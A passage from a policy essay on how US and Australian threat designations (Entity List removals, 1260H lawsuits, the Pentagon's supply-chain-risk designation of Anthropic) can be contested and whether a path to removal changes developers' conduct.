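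Outsiders will probably compare the results without studying the reasons. A manager at a Chinese developer could conclude that an American company gets a second chance after an intrusion, while a Chinese one is treated as a threat before it has done anything. The most revealing comparison would be an intrusion by a DeepSeek agent that DeepSeek reported 29 days after documenting it. If the Australian government responded with a hearing and a promise of general rules, the manager would be wrong, but few people in Beijing are likely to expect that response.

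The planned rules give Australia a way to prove them wrong without lifting the device ban. Companies that report accidents promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. If the new regulator offers that protection to Chinese developers on the same terms as American ones, Chinese developers will have a reason to report accidents even while DeepSeek remains banned from Australian officials' devices.

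## Can a threat designation be lifted, and does that matter?

Australia never told DeepSeek what it could change to get its products back onto government computers. American law gives listed companies more recourse, at least formally. A company on the Entity List can petition for removal, and one on the 1260H list can sue. Whether either route encourages a developer to behave better depends on what the developer must show to succeed.

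### Getting on and off the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee, the officials who decide who goes on the Entity List, can list an organisation without proving an offence. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS cited future risk when it listed Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in November 2026. A company can use its records to answer an accusation about a past shipment, but it can't document what it will do next year. BIS listed Megaspeed eleven days after the company announced that an American law firm would independently check its compliance, according to Global Times.

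It is harder to leave the list than to join it, because a majority of the committee can add a company, but removing one or softening its entry takes a unanimous vote. Suppose four agencies vote and each independently has an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of favouring removal. The chance that a majority of at least three agree is 82 per cent, but the chance that all four agree is only 41 per cent. Real agencies influence one another, and one that loses a vote can take the matter to more senior officials, but a single agency can still keep a reformed company on the list at this stage.

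A listed company can ask to be removed by writing to the committee and explaining why. The committee normally votes within 30 days, and the regulation allows no appeal. Export control law also rules out the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. Companies can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but these claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Xinjiang subsidiary of Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker.

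There is no public success rate for petitions, and counting removals would not give one, because some removals only delete duplicate or outdated entries. Individual cases do show that BIS removes organisations for very different reasons.

In February 2024, BIS added Sandvine to the list because Egypt had used the Canadian company's internet traffic management equipment to censor the web and monitor people. Sandvine changed its management and began to leave countries it considered undemocratic. By September, it said it had left 32 and was leaving 24 more. BIS removed it from the list in October and credited these changes.

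In 2020, BIS put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's police ministry, on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when Beijing agreed to act against the fentanyl trade. Nobody announced any change in Xinjiang. A manager at a listed Chinese developer could conclude from Sandvine's removal that reform gets a company off the list, or from the institute's removal that it is better to wait for Beijing to strike a deal.

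### Suing over the 1260H list

Companies on the Pentagon's list have had more opportunity to challenge the evidence in court. The phone maker Xiaomi did so in 2021, after the Defense Department put it on an earlier list of Chinese military companies that Americans were banned from investing in. According to the Chinese state outlet ECNS's *Court blocks Trump ban on phone maker* (2021), the department had two pieces of evidence, an award Xiaomi's founder had received for service to his country and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the head of a chilli sauce maker, and that Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI.

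The judge blocked the restrictions that March and called the designation "arbitrary and capricious", as The Verge's *Judge blocks US restrictions against Chinese smartphone maker Xiaomi* reported. The department agreed to drop the designation in May. Xiaomi got off the list without changing its conduct, by showing that the department had poor evidence for putting it there.

The drone maker DJI lost its case over the 1260H list in September 2025. The judge rejected several of the Defense Department's reasons but found enough support for the rest. DJI pointed out that it forbade customers to use its drones in combat, but the judge considered this irrelevant because the drones had substantial military uses regardless of its policy. A stricter policy would therefore not have helped DJI, although its usage policy is one of the few things a company in that position can control.

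Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, also lost in the lower court but did better on appeal. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the department must normally warn a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. This should prevent some mistakes, but it does not give a correctly listed company a way to earn removal.

Alibaba's lawsuit has so far concerned a lobbying restriction tied to its listing. The Pentagon listed the company on 8 June 2026, and Alibaba sued on 23 June. A week later, a new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed company. All of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*. Alibaba argued that the law violated its freedom of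 speech by silencing it in its dealings with the government.

Judge Eumi K. Lee suspended the lobbying restriction for Alibaba in July and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 October. Alibaba can keep lobbyists who also represent Pentagon contractors, which removes a potential obstacle to contesting its designation (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). But the judge has not ruled on the listing itself, and Alibaba remains on the list.

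### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

BIS can't put an American company on the Entity List, but procurement law lets the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) designate one a "supply chain risk". It did this to Anthropic in March 2026, though it normally keeps the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified keeping them by telling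 the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

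Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

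The department's main argument is that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Michael repeated it on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The court record describes narrower limits. Still, a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Thayer makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it should keep control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

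That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. It does less to justify Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

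| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Who ruled, and when? | Judge Rita Lin in California, 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
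| Why did the court think the department acted? | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Is the designation in force? | No | Yes, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Michael's four-page memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department installed it, and that the department and its contractors tested each new version first. The government offered nothing to rebut this and dropped the claim. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had shown it the memo before acting.

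The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation without relying on that claim. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the ruling. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law depends on what the company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

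Five weeks earlier, the same appeals court had insisted on advance notice for Hesai and refused to assume that a reply would make no difference. In Anthropic's case it excused the lack of notice because of urgency, pointing out that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. According to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the court also held that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. An exception for urgency is reasonable, but a government can often claim urgency, so companies can't count on a chance to respond.

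On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the surviving designation does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

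### What other developers could learn

The two rulings imply different risks for developers that set usage limits. If Lin is right about the department's motive, a developer could keep the same limits as Anthropic and avoid designation by saying nothing in public. That silence would still hurt cooperation, because other developers and governments could not learn from its reasons. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the limits themselves create the risk, even if a developer negotiates them quietly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

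There is some evidence of alarm. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about risks. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or people supporting its case, and fear of designation does not prove that anyone changed policy.

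No developer is known to have dropped a usage limit because of what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. But three days earlier, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the designation alone can't explain their terms.

A foreign government negotiating limits on military AI might still take notice. It could ask American developers to promise not to supply autonomous weapons, but it now knows that Washington may penalise them for keeping it. The department could answer that elected governments should make these rules, and that one company's limit achieves little if the military can buy from its competitors. A law or treaty would bind every supplier, but until governments agree on one, a developer's own terms may be the only limit beyond existing law.

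### Does a way out change conduct?

Anthropic knew more precisely than Zhipu or NSO what its government wanted, and it still refused. In terms of the compliance inequality, complying was hard to accept because Anthropic considered the two limits essential to its founding purpose, while the penalty was large but bearable. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin's preliminary injunction in March limited the immediate damage, and the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

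Giving in also might not have protected Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that it would, but the government said in court that it worried Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the terms.

Sandvine is the best example of a company that changed its conduct to get a designation lifted. ZTE also met specific demands quickly once its ban took effect. But Sandvine came from an allied country and could choose its own customers, whereas Beijing might not let a Chinese developer make comparable changes. Nobody has compared companies that knew how to get off a list with similar companies that didn't, so the claim that clear conditions improve conduct is inferred from a few cases and the theory of incentives.

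The evidence that review catches mistakes is firmer. A judge found that the department had weak grounds for listing Xiaomi, and Anthropic's lawsuit exposed a central technical error in Michael's memo. Fewer mistakes should make careful developers more confident that good conduct will protect them, but no study shows that this has happened.

The possibility of removal from a list also gives a company more reason to meet whatever demand the government attaches to it. BIS removed Sandvine from its list after the company stopped serving repressive customers, while the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove limits it had adopted for safety. A government that wanted a designation to support testing before release would have to make testing a condition of removal, and BIS has published no such condition for Zhipu.
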